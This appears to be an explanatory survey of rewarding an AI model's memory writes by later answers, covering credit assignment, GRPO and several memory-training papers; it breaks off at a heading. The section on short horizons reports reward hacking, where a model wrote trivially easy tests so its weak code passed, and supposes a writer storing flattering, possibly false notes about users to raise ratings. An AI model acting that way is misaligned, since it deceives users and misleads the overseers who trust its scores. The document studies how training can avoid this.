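# Rewarding an AI system's memory writes by their usefulness in later sessions

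## What a memory write is and how a later result can score it

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, because its weights stay fixed while people use it and the text in its input disappears when the conversation ends. To give a model something like memory, developers add a program that saves notes outside the model during one conversation and puts some of them back into its input during another. Many assistants and coding agents now write such notes themselves. *Agent memory*, an overview from AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, describes two examples from the AI company Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto memory" in which the model records patterns, corrections and preferences that come up while it works. Anthropic also offers outside developers a memory tool that lets the model create, read, update and delete files in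 a directory controlled by the developer's application.

A product can get a model to save notes without training it to do so, by telling it in a prompt what to save. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Memory-R1* that existing memory systems mostly worked this way, with no learning signal tied to the quality of the notes. They instead trained a model to take notes, scoring each change to the memory store by whether a later question was answered correctly. Scoring a model on later results may also teach it to act now for the sake of later conversations. Developers want some of this in a model that takes notes, but some safety researchers want to avoid training it by accident.

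### From one session to the next

A *session* is one continuous interaction. Only the *memory store*, a set of text entries outside the model's weights, carries over to later sessions. A *memory write* adds, updates or deletes an entry. The *writer* is the model that decides on writes, and the *reader* is the model that later receives some of the entries and answers or acts. One model can fill both roles in turn.

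In Yan and colleagues' system, a language model goes through a dialogue turn by turn and extracts facts that seem worth keeping. A search program fetches the existing entries that most resemble those facts. The writer receives the new facts and the fetched entries, then chooses to add, update, delete or leave the store unchanged. It also writes the text of any entry it adds or updates. When someone asks a question sessions later, the search program fetches 60 entries, 30 about each speaker, and the reader picks out the relevant ones and answers from them. The reader never gets the old dialogue, so it can't recover a fact that the writer dropped.

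One example from Yan and colleagues comes from LoCoMo, a collection of long dialogues that run over as many as 35 sessions. A speaker named Andrew says he has adopted a dog named Buddy, and in a later session he says he has adopted another, named Scout. The untrained writer deleted two entries, one about Buddy's adoption and one about how Andrew enjoys walking him, and added a new entry about Scout. Its prompt told it to delete an old fact when a new one contradicted it, and Yan and colleagues think the model took the second name for a contradiction of the first. After training, the writer made a single update that produced an entry covering both dogs. If a reader is later asked how many dogs Andrew has, it can answer two from that entry, but the Scout entry alone would give it no grounds for saying more than one.

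We can find the fault in the first writer's work in two ways. An *outcome reward* scores a write from later answers or task results. In this example, we wait for the question about the number of dogs, let the reader answer, and mark the answer wrong. A *local score* is computed when the write happens, without running any later session. Here, we compare the store with the dialogue and notice that Buddy has disappeared from the store although nobody said that Buddy had gone.

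An outcome reward and a local check for lost facts can score the same memory write differently. Deleting the entry about walks lowers the outcome reward only if a later question touches on walks, whereas the local check penalizes the deletion immediately. But the local check also penalizes the loss of facts that nobody will ever ask about.

A memory system has to be selective about what it keeps, and it has to choose before it knows what it will be asked. Disk space is cheap, but Li, Banerjee and Che (2026) point out in *EMBER* that a program must later search the stored material and pass it through the model's limited input. They allowed every method the same 8,192 tokens (word pieces) of retained source text and measured F1, the overlap between the words of the reader's answer and those of the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the most recent text scored 0.083, while keeping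 the passages that annotators had marked as evidence scored 0.450. The gap comes from the choice of what to keep, though 0.450 is roughly a ceiling because no real writer has those marks.

Long-term memory is worth optimising because users do not want to explain a standing preference again every week, and a coding agent that has to rediscover a project's constraints each morning wastes time and money. AAIF warns against the opposite error of treating a one-off choice, such as using Python for one prototype, as a permanent preference. A memory writer should be good at telling these cases apart, but whether it got them right may only become clear much later.

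### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a program or a person scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Lambert (2025) sets out the standard vocabulary in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation; here the policy is the writer, and its actions are memory writes. A *reward* is a number that measures how desirable an action or its result was. A *rollout* is one sampled run of the model through a training task, which for a memory writer might be a single write followed by a single question, or twenty sessions of writing and answering.

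When rewards arrive at several points, training usually aims at their sum, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The sum G is the *return*, and the number γ, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. Suppose one step is one session, and a write today lets the reader earn a reward of 1 three sessions from now. With γ = 0.9, that reward adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the return of today's write. With γ = 0.5 it adds 0.125, and with γ = 0 it adds nothing.

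Whether a write gets credit for a later result depends as much on what counts as a step as on the value of γ. In the usual training from human feedback, as Lambert explains, one prompt and one reply make up the whole episode, the reply has no influence on the next prompt, and practitioners set γ to 1. Even without discounting, there are no later results to credit because the episode ends with the reply. Over a rollout of twenty linked sessions, the same γ = 1 would give a write in the first session full credit for an answer in the last.

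Waiting for all those later rewards is slow and noisy, so many methods learn a *value estimate*, a prediction of the return still to come from a given situation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats learning values as a problem of assigning long-term consequences to earlier decisions, and a memory writer faces nearly the same problem. Deciding how much each earlier action contributed to a later result is called *credit assignment*.

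A value estimate can also stand in for rewards that nobody has observed. This is *bootstrapping*. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) has the definition: updating estimates from other learned estimates, without waiting for complete returns. In its simplest form, after a step from situation s to situation s′ with reward r, the rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where V is the value estimate and α sets the size of the correction. The target for V(s) is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of everything after it.

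In the example of Andrew's dogs, suppose training stops at the end of the session in which he mentions Scout, and no question follows. The reward so far is 0 whatever the writer did. To use illustrative numbers, a value estimate from earlier training might give 0.8 to a store with both dogs and 0.4 to a store with only Scout. With γ = 0.9, the target is then 0.72 for the update and 0.36 for the deletion. Training therefore favors the update because of its estimated value in sessions that this rollout never ran. Short rollouts thus don't guarantee that training optimizes only for reward within the rollout.

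### Comparing rollouts in a group

Much current training of language models does not use a learned value estimate. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, samples several rollouts from the same starting point and compares each rollout's reward with the group's average, which serves as the baseline.

For example, four rollouts might start from the same store and the same remark about Scout. In two of them the writer updates the Buddy entry, and in the other two it deletes that entry and adds a new one. When the question about the number of dogs follows, the answers earn 1 after an update and 0 after a deletion. Subtracting the group mean of 0.5 leaves +0.5 for each update and −0.5 for each deletion. Standard GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also 0.5, to get *advantages* of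 +1 and −1. Training then makes the updates more likely and the deletions less likely.

*OR Else* (2026) cautions that the size of the advantage estimate varies with how one computes the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared differences by three instead of four, as statisticians do for a sample, gives ±0.87 in this example. Some variants, including the one Li and colleagues use for their memory writer, don't divide by the standard deviation and keep ±0.5. The signs stay the same in every case. If all four answers had been right, all four advantages would be zero and the writer would learn nothing from the group, however good or bad the notes were in other respects.

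In its common form, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as Lambert notes. If a rollout contains thirty writes and ends in one correct answer, all thirty get the same credit, including those the answer didn't depend on. The calculation also has no term for time, so rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 yield the same advantages whether the question about the dogs comes a minute or fifty sessions after the write. How far ahead a write can earn credit therefore depends on where the designer places the question, not on GRPO itself.

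### Reward span and planning horizon

The *reward span* is the number of sessions after a write that still affect the write's training reward. The training setup determines it, so it can be calculated before training starts. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the trained writer's choices are sensitive to consequences, and measuring it requires experiments on the finished model.

A writer's reward span does not by itself show how far ahead the writer plans. A writer with a reward span of ten sessions may still have learned nothing about sessions as such. The rule "When two facts are compatible, keep both" would have kept Buddy in memory, and it helps next week and next year alike, but a model can follow it without representing next year at all. Conversely, a writer trained with a reward span of zero might carry over habits of planning far ahead from pretraining on human text, or from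 other reinforcement learning on long tasks.

A *myopic objective* is a training objective that gives an action no credit for effects beyond a short, fixed span. The strictest version sets the discount factor γ to 0, so only the immediate reward counts. A model trained on a myopic objective need not behave short-sightedly. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) compare this to models that learn only to predict the next token but still write coherent paragraphs.

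### Why some safety researchers want short horizons

Farquhar and colleagues start from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score through behaviour that its designers would reject if they understood it. Some reward hacks take a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. Others need preparation, where an early action that earns little by itself makes a later score easy to get. Farquhar and colleagues worry most about this second kind, because a long chain of harmless-looking steps is hard for an overseer to judge. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the later reward back to the preparatory step and so reinforces it. A myopic objective does not pass that reward back, so training gives the model no reason to set up later rewards.

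One of their experiments shows the mechanism in a two-step task. A language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded if it passed those tests. The model also received a separate reward for writing valid and correct tests, but not for making them thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests that its poor code could pass. The myopic version used the same rewards at each step, but the reward for the code no longer counted toward the test-writing step. It earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

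A memory write looks much like the first step in that experiment, since it leaves text for a later step to use. Suppose user ratings determine the reward for later sessions. An entry reading "this user dislikes being corrected" could raise those ratings whether or not it is true, and an outcome reward would credit the entry for the increase. Training could therefore favour such entries without anyone intending it.

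Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that myopic training has limits. It does not prevent hacks that need only one step. It removes training's incentive for long-range schemes, but a model could still acquire them from some other source. It can also reduce performance, because a model that never gets credit for distant results will not discover good strategies that its overseers failed to foresee. In early 2025 they thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of that time and presented it as preparation for much stronger ones. The loss of performance seems especially awkward for memory, since the whole purpose of a note is to be useful in later sessions.

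Farquhar and colleagues get around this by having an overseer, either a person or a model, judge at each step how useful the action is likely to be. That judgement becomes part of the immediate reward. For a memory writer, this would be a local score, given when a judge reads the entry covering both dogs and approves of it without seeing any later session. The judge has to predict the outcome rather than simulate it, because a score obtained by simulation can still be an outcome reward even if it arrives immediately. When Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval by running a frozen copy of the model forward and scoring what happened, the multi-step hacking came back, because the model being trained learned to exploit the frozen one.

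Two questions about this kind of training remain open. The first is what planning horizon a delayed reward actually produces in a writer, since we can infer from the reward span only what the training could have taught. The second is whether local scores avoid producing a long planning horizon, even when the judge that assigns them tries to predict what will be useful next month.

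## Setting up training that scores writes by later answers

To reward memory writes by later answers, a developer needs dialogues that come with questions and correct answers. The writer turns each dialogue into a memory store. A search program and a reader then use that store to answer the questions. A scoring program converts the answers into a reward, and a training algorithm uses the reward to update the writer. At every step, the developer makes a choice that changes which writes earn reward.

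### Choosing conversations and questions

Yan and colleagues took their questions from LoCoMo: 152 for training, 81 for validation and 1,307 for testing. They left out LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which have no reference answers and so can't produce a reward. The rewards in training therefore didn't depend on how useful the writer's notes were for answering trick questions.

In *Mem-α*, Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025) used more varied material. They collected 4,139 training instances, each a stream of text split into chunks, with questions about the whole stream. The texts include encyclopedia passages, personal dialogues, book chapters, and lists of labelled sentences from which the system must work out how to label new ones. Reinforcement learning on long streams takes a lot of compute, so they trained on a balanced subset of 562 instances, which still took three days on 32 Nvidia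 H100 chips.

The reward measures a memory store's quality more precisely when there are more questions per store. Wang and colleagues' instances of encyclopedia text have about 95 questions each, so one more correct answer raises the share of correct answers by about 0.01. Their instances from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, have four questions each, so one more correct answer raises the share by 0.25. With four questions, most entries are irrelevant to all of them, and a good store can score badly because the questions happened to be about information it lacks.

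### Hiding the question from the writer

Some memory systems show the writer the question before it reads anything. MemAgent, for example, reads a long text chunk by chunk and rewrites a running note with the question available throughout. If the question is how many dogs Andrew has, the writer can keep a tally, discard everything else, and still earn the full outcome reward. Training then teaches the writer to extract an answer instead of choosing what to keep, and the writer has to reread the whole history for every new question.

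Li and colleagues use the term pre-query retention for the harder task of writing to memory before the question is known. MemAgent scored an F1 of 0.463 when it could see the question, about the same as the 0.450 they got by keeping the annotated evidence. When they adapted it to write before seeing the question, it scored 0.131. The adapted version also had to stay within their 8,192-token limit, so hiding the question may not account for the whole drop.

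Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, ran a similar comparison on 13 tests. MemAgent's average score fell from 48.3 to 29.6 when it wrote its notes without seeing the question. The drop came entirely from the seven factual recall tests, where its average fell from 59.9 to 17.7. On the six classification tests, its average rose from 34.7 to 43.4. A high recall score from a system that saw the question is therefore weak evidence of how well it would write notes for unknown questions.

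Training data can reveal part of a question even when the writer is not given its text. Yan and colleagues withheld the questions from the writer, but each training example paired a turn of dialogue with the questions linked to it, so the turn tended to contain something that a question would ask about. A writer trained this way gets little practice at recognising remarks that will never be needed. Wang and colleagues' prompt told the writer to record labelled sentences as pairs of a sample and its label. Their classification questions require exactly this information, so the prompt indicated the type of question to come, though not the question itself.

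### Building the store

For each example in Yan and colleagues' training, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first builds a temporary store from the preceding turns of the dialogue (24 turns in their description, but 50 in their pseudocode). The writer then makes only one decision, about the new information, and the linked question follows directly.

This makes the reward easy to interpret, because the rollouts in a group start from the same partly built store and differ in a single write. Any difference in their rewards comes from that write or from randomness in the reader. But the writer trains on notes that another model wrote, and in use it will have to work with its own earlier mistakes. The reward also doesn't reflect what happens to the entry later, such as whether a careless update ten turns on destroys it.

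Yan and colleagues also describe a second procedure, in which the writer starts with an empty store and goes through a whole dialogue before facing a question. A single reward then covers every write in the dialogue. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose between the two procedures, because the second applies the reward to much earlier writes.

Wang and colleagues always use the whole stream. Their writer begins with an empty store, reads about ten chunks in a typical training instance, and can make several writes after each. The store has three parts: a summary of at most 512 tokens that stays in the writer's context, a list of facts, and a list of dated events. Questions come only after the last chunk, and the reader answers them from the final store alone, so an early entry that the writer later deletes contributes nothing to the answers, even if it was good when written.

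### Fixing the search program and the reader

If the reader changes during training, a rise in correct answers could come from better notes or from better reading. Yan and colleagues therefore freeze the reader while they train the writer, then freeze the writer and train the reader. Wang and colleagues train only the writer, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. A fixed search program picks entries from the lists, and a larger frozen model, Qwen3-32B, uses those entries to answer.

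The reward then measures how useful an entry is to a particular reader that receives entries through a particular search program. Wang and colleagues search with BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. An entry reading "Scout joined the household in autumn" shares no words with "How many dogs does Andrew have?", so it may never reach the reader, and then it gets no reward even though it is accurate. Training can teach the writer to phrase entries so that a keyword search finds them, which is useful as long as the developer keeps the same kind of search.

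The developer also has to decide whether the reader can see the original dialogue. If it can, it may answer correctly even after a bad write, and the writer gets rewarded for that write. Yan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both avoid this by letting the reader use only the memory store.

### Turning answers into a reward

Yan and colleagues use the simplest rule available, which gives the writer a reward of 1 if the reader's answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Its main advantage is that no human has to judge individual writes. But a correct answer in different words also scores 0, such as "Buddy and Scout, so two" where the reference has "2 dogs". If the frozen reader phrases its answer that way in every rollout, the whole group scores 0 and the writer learns nothing from that question, even though its notes may have been good.

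Wang and colleagues combine four quantities. After the writer has finished its writes for chunk t, its reward for that chunk is

r_t = r₁ + r₂,t + βr₃ + γr₄,t.

- r₁ is correctness, the reader's score on the questions about the stream.
- r₂,t is the share of the writer's tool calls for chunk t that have the right format and run without error.
- r₃ is compression, 1 minus the length of the final store divided by the length of the input.
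- r₄,t is the share of the writes for chunk t that another language model, Qwen3-32B, judges to be valid for the part of the store they go into.

Here γ is a weight, unrelated to the discount factor. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.05. They give γ as 1 in one place and 0.1 in another, but their table of variants lists their main results under γ = 0.1.

Correctness and compression depend on the final store, so every chunk in the rollout receives the same value for them. Suppose the reader answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the store is half as long as the input. After chunk 3, the writer makes four writes, all of which run and three of which the judge accepts. Its reward is 0.7 + 1 + 0.025 + 0.075 = 1.8. After chunk 4, all its writes run and the judge accepts them all, so its reward is 1.825. The 0.025 difference comes from the judge's score, not from how useful the notes turned out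 to be. Even if the writer deleted Buddy from the store at chunk 3, that chunk still gets 0.7 for correctness, like every other chunk.

The correctness score compares rollouts. If another pass through the same stream produces a store that supports 80 correct answers, all of its chunks gain 0.1, and training favours everything the writer did on that pass, including its mistakes. Over many streams, training should favour useful habits because they appear more often in the better passes, but a single comparison can't separate them from the mistakes.

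Li and colleagues make the other terms conditional on the answer. With Q for the quality of the final answer, from 0 to 1, they reward a rollout by

Q × (0.45 + 0.25E + 0.15L + 0.10P + 0.05W) − 0.2 × (overrun ÷ budget).

E measures how much of the relevant evidence remained in the store, L how highly the search ranked it, P how little irrelevant material the reader selected with it, and W whether the writes preserved their sources properly. All four run from 0 to 1. A fully correct answer earns 0.45 if the other terms are all zero and 1 if they are all perfect. A wrong answer earns nothing, even if the store contains all the right evidence. This prevents the writer from being rewarded for evidence that doesn't help answer questions, but it also denies the writer credit when it stored the right evidence and the reader still answered incorrectly.

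### Updating the writer

Yan and colleagues trained the writer with GRPO and, separately, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that learns a value estimate alongside the policy and limits how much one update can change the policy. Each of their GRPO groups consists of alternative writes to the same store. In Wang and colleagues' work, each group contains eight complete passes through a stream, so training compares ways of taking notes on the whole text.

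Li and colleagues run 16 rollouts and compute the reward from the complete chain of writing, searching and answering. In batches that train the writer, they update it only on its writes for one part of the stream in each rollout, and they choose different parts in different batches. Those writes receive credit for an answer that comes much later, but how much each one contributed remains unknown.

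### How much reinforcement learning added in Memory-R1

Yan and colleagues compared their reinforcement-learning systems with Mem0, a memory system in which the model takes notes by following a prompt, and with a version they trained by imitation. The imitation version had the same structure and training data as the reinforcement-learning systems, but it learned by copying traces from OpenAI's GPT-5. The table gives their LoCoMo results for two base models. F1 ranges from 0 to 100, and the judge score is the percentage of answers that a separate language model marked as correct.

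| Method | F1, Llama-3.1-8B | Judge, Llama-3.1-8B | F1, Qwen-2.5-7B | Judge, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, prompt only | 30.41 | 45.68 | 30.61 | 53.30 |
| Imitation of GPT-5 | 42.81 | 58.76 | 39.51 | 61.13 |
| PPO | 41.05 | 57.54 | 41.72 | 59.53 |
| GRPO | 45.02 | 62.74 | 43.14 | 61.51 |

With Llama, GRPO beats Mem0 by 14.61 F1 points. Imitating a stronger model gains 12.40 points over Mem0, so GRPO's advantage over imitation is 2.21 points, or about 15 percent of the total improvement. PPO does worse than imitation. With Qwen, GRPO beats imitation by 3.63 points in F1 but by only 0.38 in the judge's scores.

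Even after these subtractions, reinforcement learning is useful to a developer who has no stronger model to copy, because the GRPO version reached its score from 152 questions and their answers, without any GPT-5 traces. But a method that never scored writes by later answers came close to the same result, so there is little reason to think that such scoring produced most of the gain.

The complete system also includes a trained reader, which accounts for a good part of the improvement. On Llama, Yan and colleagues found that training only the writer with GRPO raised F1 from 26.73 to 33.05, while training only the reader raised it to 37.54. For judging the training of memory writes, the 6.32-point gain from the writer alone is a better guide than the headline figure.

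Li and colleagues tested an adapted Memory-R1 under the same token limit as the adapted MemAgent. Memory-R1 reached an F1 of 0.157, against 0.176 for a hand-written rule that saves source snippets and 0.302 for the best version of their own system. The margins of error on the two lower scores overlap. The token limit also counts source text, which suits a system that stores excerpts better than one that paraphrases. Still, the result suggests that a memory writer with good LoCoMo scores may not select well what to save when space is short.

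### What training changed in Mem-α

The effect of reinforcement learning is easier to see in Wang and colleagues' results, because they compared the same model with the same memory structure before and after training. Its average score on validation data rose from 0.389 to 0.642. GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, scored 0.517 with the same structure and no training. Qwen3-32B scored 0.588 when given the text itself, up to about 32,000 tokens. Using the model's notes was therefore considerably worse than using the text directly until the model was trained, when it became slightly better.

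The trained writer also stored about twice as much, averaging 7,900 tokens to the untrained model's 3,900, from inputs of around 10,800 tokens. At a weight of 0.05, the compression term lowers the reward by only about 0.02 for that growth, while the score rose by 0.25. The writer may have learned partly to write more down. Comparing the models at equal store sizes would show how much of the gain comes from choosing better what to keep, but Wang and colleagues' figures don't separate the two effects.

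Varying the weights confirms that the minor terms can strongly affect the writer. Removing the validity term lowered the average score from 0.642 to 0.543, which Wang and colleagues describe as catastrophic, although it is still well above the untrained model's score. Removing the compression term lowered the average only to 0.630, but raising its weight to 0.2 lowered the average to 0.525. On one classification task, that higher weight made the writer almost stop saving examples. Its store shrank from 6,500 tokens to 800, and its score fell from 0.658 to 0.176. At a weight of 0.4, the score on the same task was back up to 0.405. A heavier penalty should not help, so training runs with these settings probably vary a good deal by chance.

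Wang and colleagues trained the writer on streams of at most 30,000 tokens and tested it on much longer ones, up to 474,000. It averaged 0.592 over nine tests, compared with 0.502 for a method that keeps the full text and retrieves the two best-matching chunks for each question. On the longest stream, which requires the reader to combine several documents, the trained writer scored 0.680 and plain retrieval scored 0.450. On LongMemEval, the trained writer scored lower than plain retrieval, 0.520 to 0.581.

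The result is impressive for so small a model, but seven of the nine tests use a single stream each, with 100 questions, so one stretch of notes that happened to be poor could change the score for a whole test. For the longest stream, the writer's store held 323,000 tokens, about two thirds as many as the stream itself. The longer tests also repeat the same kind of work more times, with 219 chunks in the longest stream compared with about ten typically in training. A writer can do well on them by handling each chunk well, without looking any further ahead than it did in training.

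### Training the writer and the reader together

Zhang and colleagues train the reader instead of keeping it frozen. The same model takes the notes and later answers the questions, and it is trained on both activities. For each text, they sample 16 complete passes of note-taking, then have the model answer the same set of questions from each of the 16 resulting stores. A text with ten chunks and five questions yields 160 stretches of note-taking, one per chunk and pass, and 80 attempted answers.

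The reward for each stretch of note-taking is the average score on all the later questions, plus 0.5 times the fraction of its own tool calls that were valid. If a store supports four correct answers out of five, every stretch that contributed to it receives 0.8 plus up to 0.5 for tool use. As in Wang and colleagues' method, the writer gets credit for the store as a whole. Averaging over several questions favours notes that help with many of them, because an entry that helps with one question but displaces notes needed for four others lowers the average.

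Writing notes and answering questions need separate baselines. An answer to a hard question should be compared only with other answers to that question, and notes only with other notes on the same text. When Zhang and colleagues put answers and notes into one group, the average score over their 13 tests fell from 75.86 to 69.96. Training the writer and the reader in separate stages gave 64.65, and the system without reinforcement learning scored 59.71.

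Joint training therefore seems to help substantially, but the 16-point gain over the untrained system doesn't measure how much the memory writes improved, because the model also learned to answer and its reader can search the original text as well as the store. A version that took no notes and learned only to search and answer still reached 62.61. When the full system lost access to the original text, its average fell to 57.74. On these tests the original text evidently made up for many gaps in the notes, and a writer is rewarded for an answer whether it came from the notes or the original text.

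Zhang and colleagues' other benchmark, Ledger-QA, depends much more on the notes. In its synthetic dialogues, a user mentions purchases over many sessions, and the system has to answer questions about such things as total spending. No single passage contains the answer. A version of the system trained on this task scored 53.02 on average, compared with 30.45 before reinforcement learning, and it used only the store in 92 percent of the answers that Zhang and colleagues traced. To check whether training had merely improved its arithmetic, they also had it add five random amounts 100,000 times. Its accuracy was 25.4 percent before training and 25.1 percent after, so the higher Ledger-QA score most likely came from keeping and using better records.

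With 500 sessions, the trained system scored only 25, while MemAgent scored 11.5 even though it saw the question first. Getting three out of four answers wrong would be poor for a household ledger, but this result is the clearest evidence among these experiments that outcome rewards can improve notes whose value depends on hundreds of separate sessions.

### Scoring the write without asking a question

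All of these methods need an answer before they can score a write. *BetaMem* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a writer with GRPO but uses a local score. The system keeps records for robots and other agents that observe the world through cameras and microphones. Its writer receives a short window of observations and the existing memory, and produces a list of writes.

Training begins with imitation. A stronger model processes the observations, a program repairs or removes writes that break any of 26 rules, and the writer learns from the corrected examples. To determine what a good record of each window would contain, Liu and colleagues then run the partly trained writer over every training video four times and collect the items it recorded in at least two runs. A teacher model checks these items against the original frames, without seeing later frames or the answers to test questions.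 Liu and colleagues drop items that the frames contradict and give extra weight to confirmed items that the writer often missed.

During reinforcement learning, the writer produces eight lists for the same window. A list that the software can't parse scores −1. Any other list gets a positive score of at most 1, which rises with the share of target items it covers and falls with unsupported claims, duplicates and needless updates.

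The writer gets a separate score for each window, so a bad deletion no longer gets the same reward as good notes from elsewhere in the stream. But the list of targets can miss useful details. If the writer picks out a certain kind of detail in only one run out of four, that detail never becomes a target, even if users might often ask about it later. An outcome reward would penalise the omission as soon as a user asked about the detail.

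Liu and colleagues report that training raised the share of outputs that pass their checks from 50.9 to 86.2 percent. Since the reward uses closely related checks, this mostly confirms that the writer learned what it was trained to do. The better evidence is an accuracy of 92.08 percent on LoCoMo, as graded by a language model, because the reward didn't use the later questions. But that figure comes from a complete system with its own search, evidence archive and reader, so its lead over the 62.74 in Yan and colleagues' table doesn't show which way of rewarding writes is better.

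## Carrying reward back over many sessions

Most of the training described so far gives every write in a rollout the same reward. That can work when a rollout has ten chunks of text and a hundred questions. Over dozens of sessions, each write affects the final result less, while chance and other writes affect it more.

### How many samples a small effect takes

Suppose a write raises the probability of later success by 0.02, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.4, as they do when a system succeeds about 80 percent of the time. To find out whether this write is better than an alternative, we compare the average outcomes that follow each. With n samples of each write, the standard error of the difference is

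0.4 × √(2/n).

For a difference of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.01, which takes about 3,200 samples of each write. A GRPO group usually has 8 or 16 rollouts. Even with 3,200 samples, a two-standard-error test would miss the difference about half the time, because the measured difference falls below 0.02 as often as above it.

Training doesn't have to settle every such comparison separately, because the same writing habit comes up in many dialogues and evidence about it accumulates. But the number of samples needed grows with the variance of the reward. If the reward sums the scores for 20 independent answers and the write can affect only one of them, the variance is 20 times as large and the comparison takes 64,000 samples of each write.

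The same arithmetic shows that training needs fewer samples if it scores a write only on the questions the write affects. Suppose the average effect is 0.02 because the write raises success by 0.3 on one question in fifteen and does nothing for the other fourteen. If training scores the write on that one question, about 14 samples of each write are enough. Much of the work on credit assignment tries to do something like this, either by working out which later results a write could have affected or by holding everything else constant.

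Learned value estimates also have trouble with long delays. The simplest bootstrapping rule moves value back one step per update, so a reward that comes 500 steps after an action takes many updates to affect that action's estimated value. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the reward contributes 0.7 percent of its original size to that estimate.

### Earlier methods from games and mazes

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning worked on this problem in video games and simulated mazes before anyone trained language models to keep notes. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to predict an episode's final return from the part seen so far, then uses each change in the prediction as an immediate reward.

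For a memory writer, such a network might predict a 0.5 chance that the reader will correctly say how many dogs Andrew has. The prediction rises to 0.8 when the writer saves an entry that mentions both dogs, stays there through ten unrelated sessions, and reaches 1 when the reader answers correctly. The first step of the episode earns the initial 0.5, the write immediately earns 0.3, and the answer earns 0.2, so the total is still 1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that redistributing reward in this way, without changing the total, leaves the best policies the same.

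How well the method works depends on what the network learns. For example, if users who talk a lot about their pets also tend to ask easy questions, the prediction may rise at any mention of a pet, and the writer would receive reward for entries that made no difference.

*Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced Temporal Value Transport, which uses the agent's memory reads to assign reward to earlier moments. The agent stores a record of each moment and can search those records later. When it reads an old record strongly enough, the algorithm adds part of the agent's current value prediction to the reward at the moment the record was made.

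In one task used to test Temporal Value Transport, the agent can look for a coloured square, then spends a while collecting apples for points, and finally has to pick the matching colour. Looking at the square earns nothing by itself, and the points for apples add noise to any method that waits for the total reward. Temporal Value Transport skips the apple collecting when it carries reward back, because the agent doesn't need to recall the apples when it picks the colour.

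A memory store allows something similar, since the search program can log which entries the reader received before each answer. But assigning credit from this log rewards every entry the reader received, including ones it ignored. It also gives no credit for a good deletion, because a deleted entry can't appear in the log.

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, train a model to predict each reward as a sum of contributions, one from each earlier state. The agent then receives a state's learned contribution as an extra reward whenever it reaches that state. This helped in the Atari game Skiing, where the player finds out only at the end how many gates it missed. They reported solving the game 25 times faster than the best published method. Because the model adds contributions, it has trouble with two actions that help only in combination,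 such as saving Buddy's name in one entry and his breed in another when the question needs both.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can look directly at anything in their input, which might seem to remove the need for such methods. Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* by separating the ability to remember an old observation when it becomes relevant from the ability to learn which old action led to a reward.

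*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* tests agents in a corridor with a turn at the end. In the version that tests memory, the agent sees at the start which way it will have to turn. Transformers could still solve this when the turn came 1,500 steps later. In the version that tests credit assignment, the agent must first go and look at a sign that shows the direction, and this action is rewarded only at the far end. Here transformers had no advantage over older recurrent networks. Looking back over a long input lets a network use an old fact, but it doesn't help the learning algorithm credit the earlier action that made the fact available. For memory systems, this suggests that a longer input window should help a model use stored memories much more than it helps train the model that writes them.

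*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a further ability, which is replacing remembered information when it goes out of date. Simple recurrent networks did this more reliably than transformer agents, which often failed when the task required more than retaining a fact. These were small agents in artificial tasks, so the ranking may not carry over to a language model that edits text entries. The distinction between retaining and replacing information still applies, because a model that has learned to keep both of Andrew's dogs in memory also needs to learn to update that memory when he gives one away.

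### When two writes can be compared fairly

Research on credit assignment has since moved largely to language models. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, collected 69 papers on the subject published between January 2024 and July 2026. Agents in these papers often take from ten to more than a hundred turns to finish a task and usually get a reward only at the end.

Zhang also sets out when comparing two actions measures their effect. We restore the exact state before the action, try each action from there, and continue both runs under the same later policy, scoring rule and sources of randomness. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of how much better one action is than the other under those conditions.

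Logs of past behaviour are not enough for this, and one of Zhang's proofs shows how badly they can fail. To put the proof in terms of memory, suppose a writer saves a note for half of all users, choosing them by something the log doesn't record, and every later answer is right. Two different situations could produce exactly this log. The notes may have been necessary for the users who got them and would have done no harm to the others, in which case saving a note raises success by 0.5 on average. Or they may have been unnecessary for those users and would have misled the others, in which case saving a note lowers success by 0.5 on average.

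A memory store is easier to restore than most things an agent works with, because a program can copy its text exactly. The rest of the situation may be harder to restore. In a recorded dialogue, the later remarks are fixed, so a second run needs little more than a copy of the store and the remaining transcript. A live user may respond differently to a different answer, and can't be returned to an earlier state.

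### Running a session again from the same store

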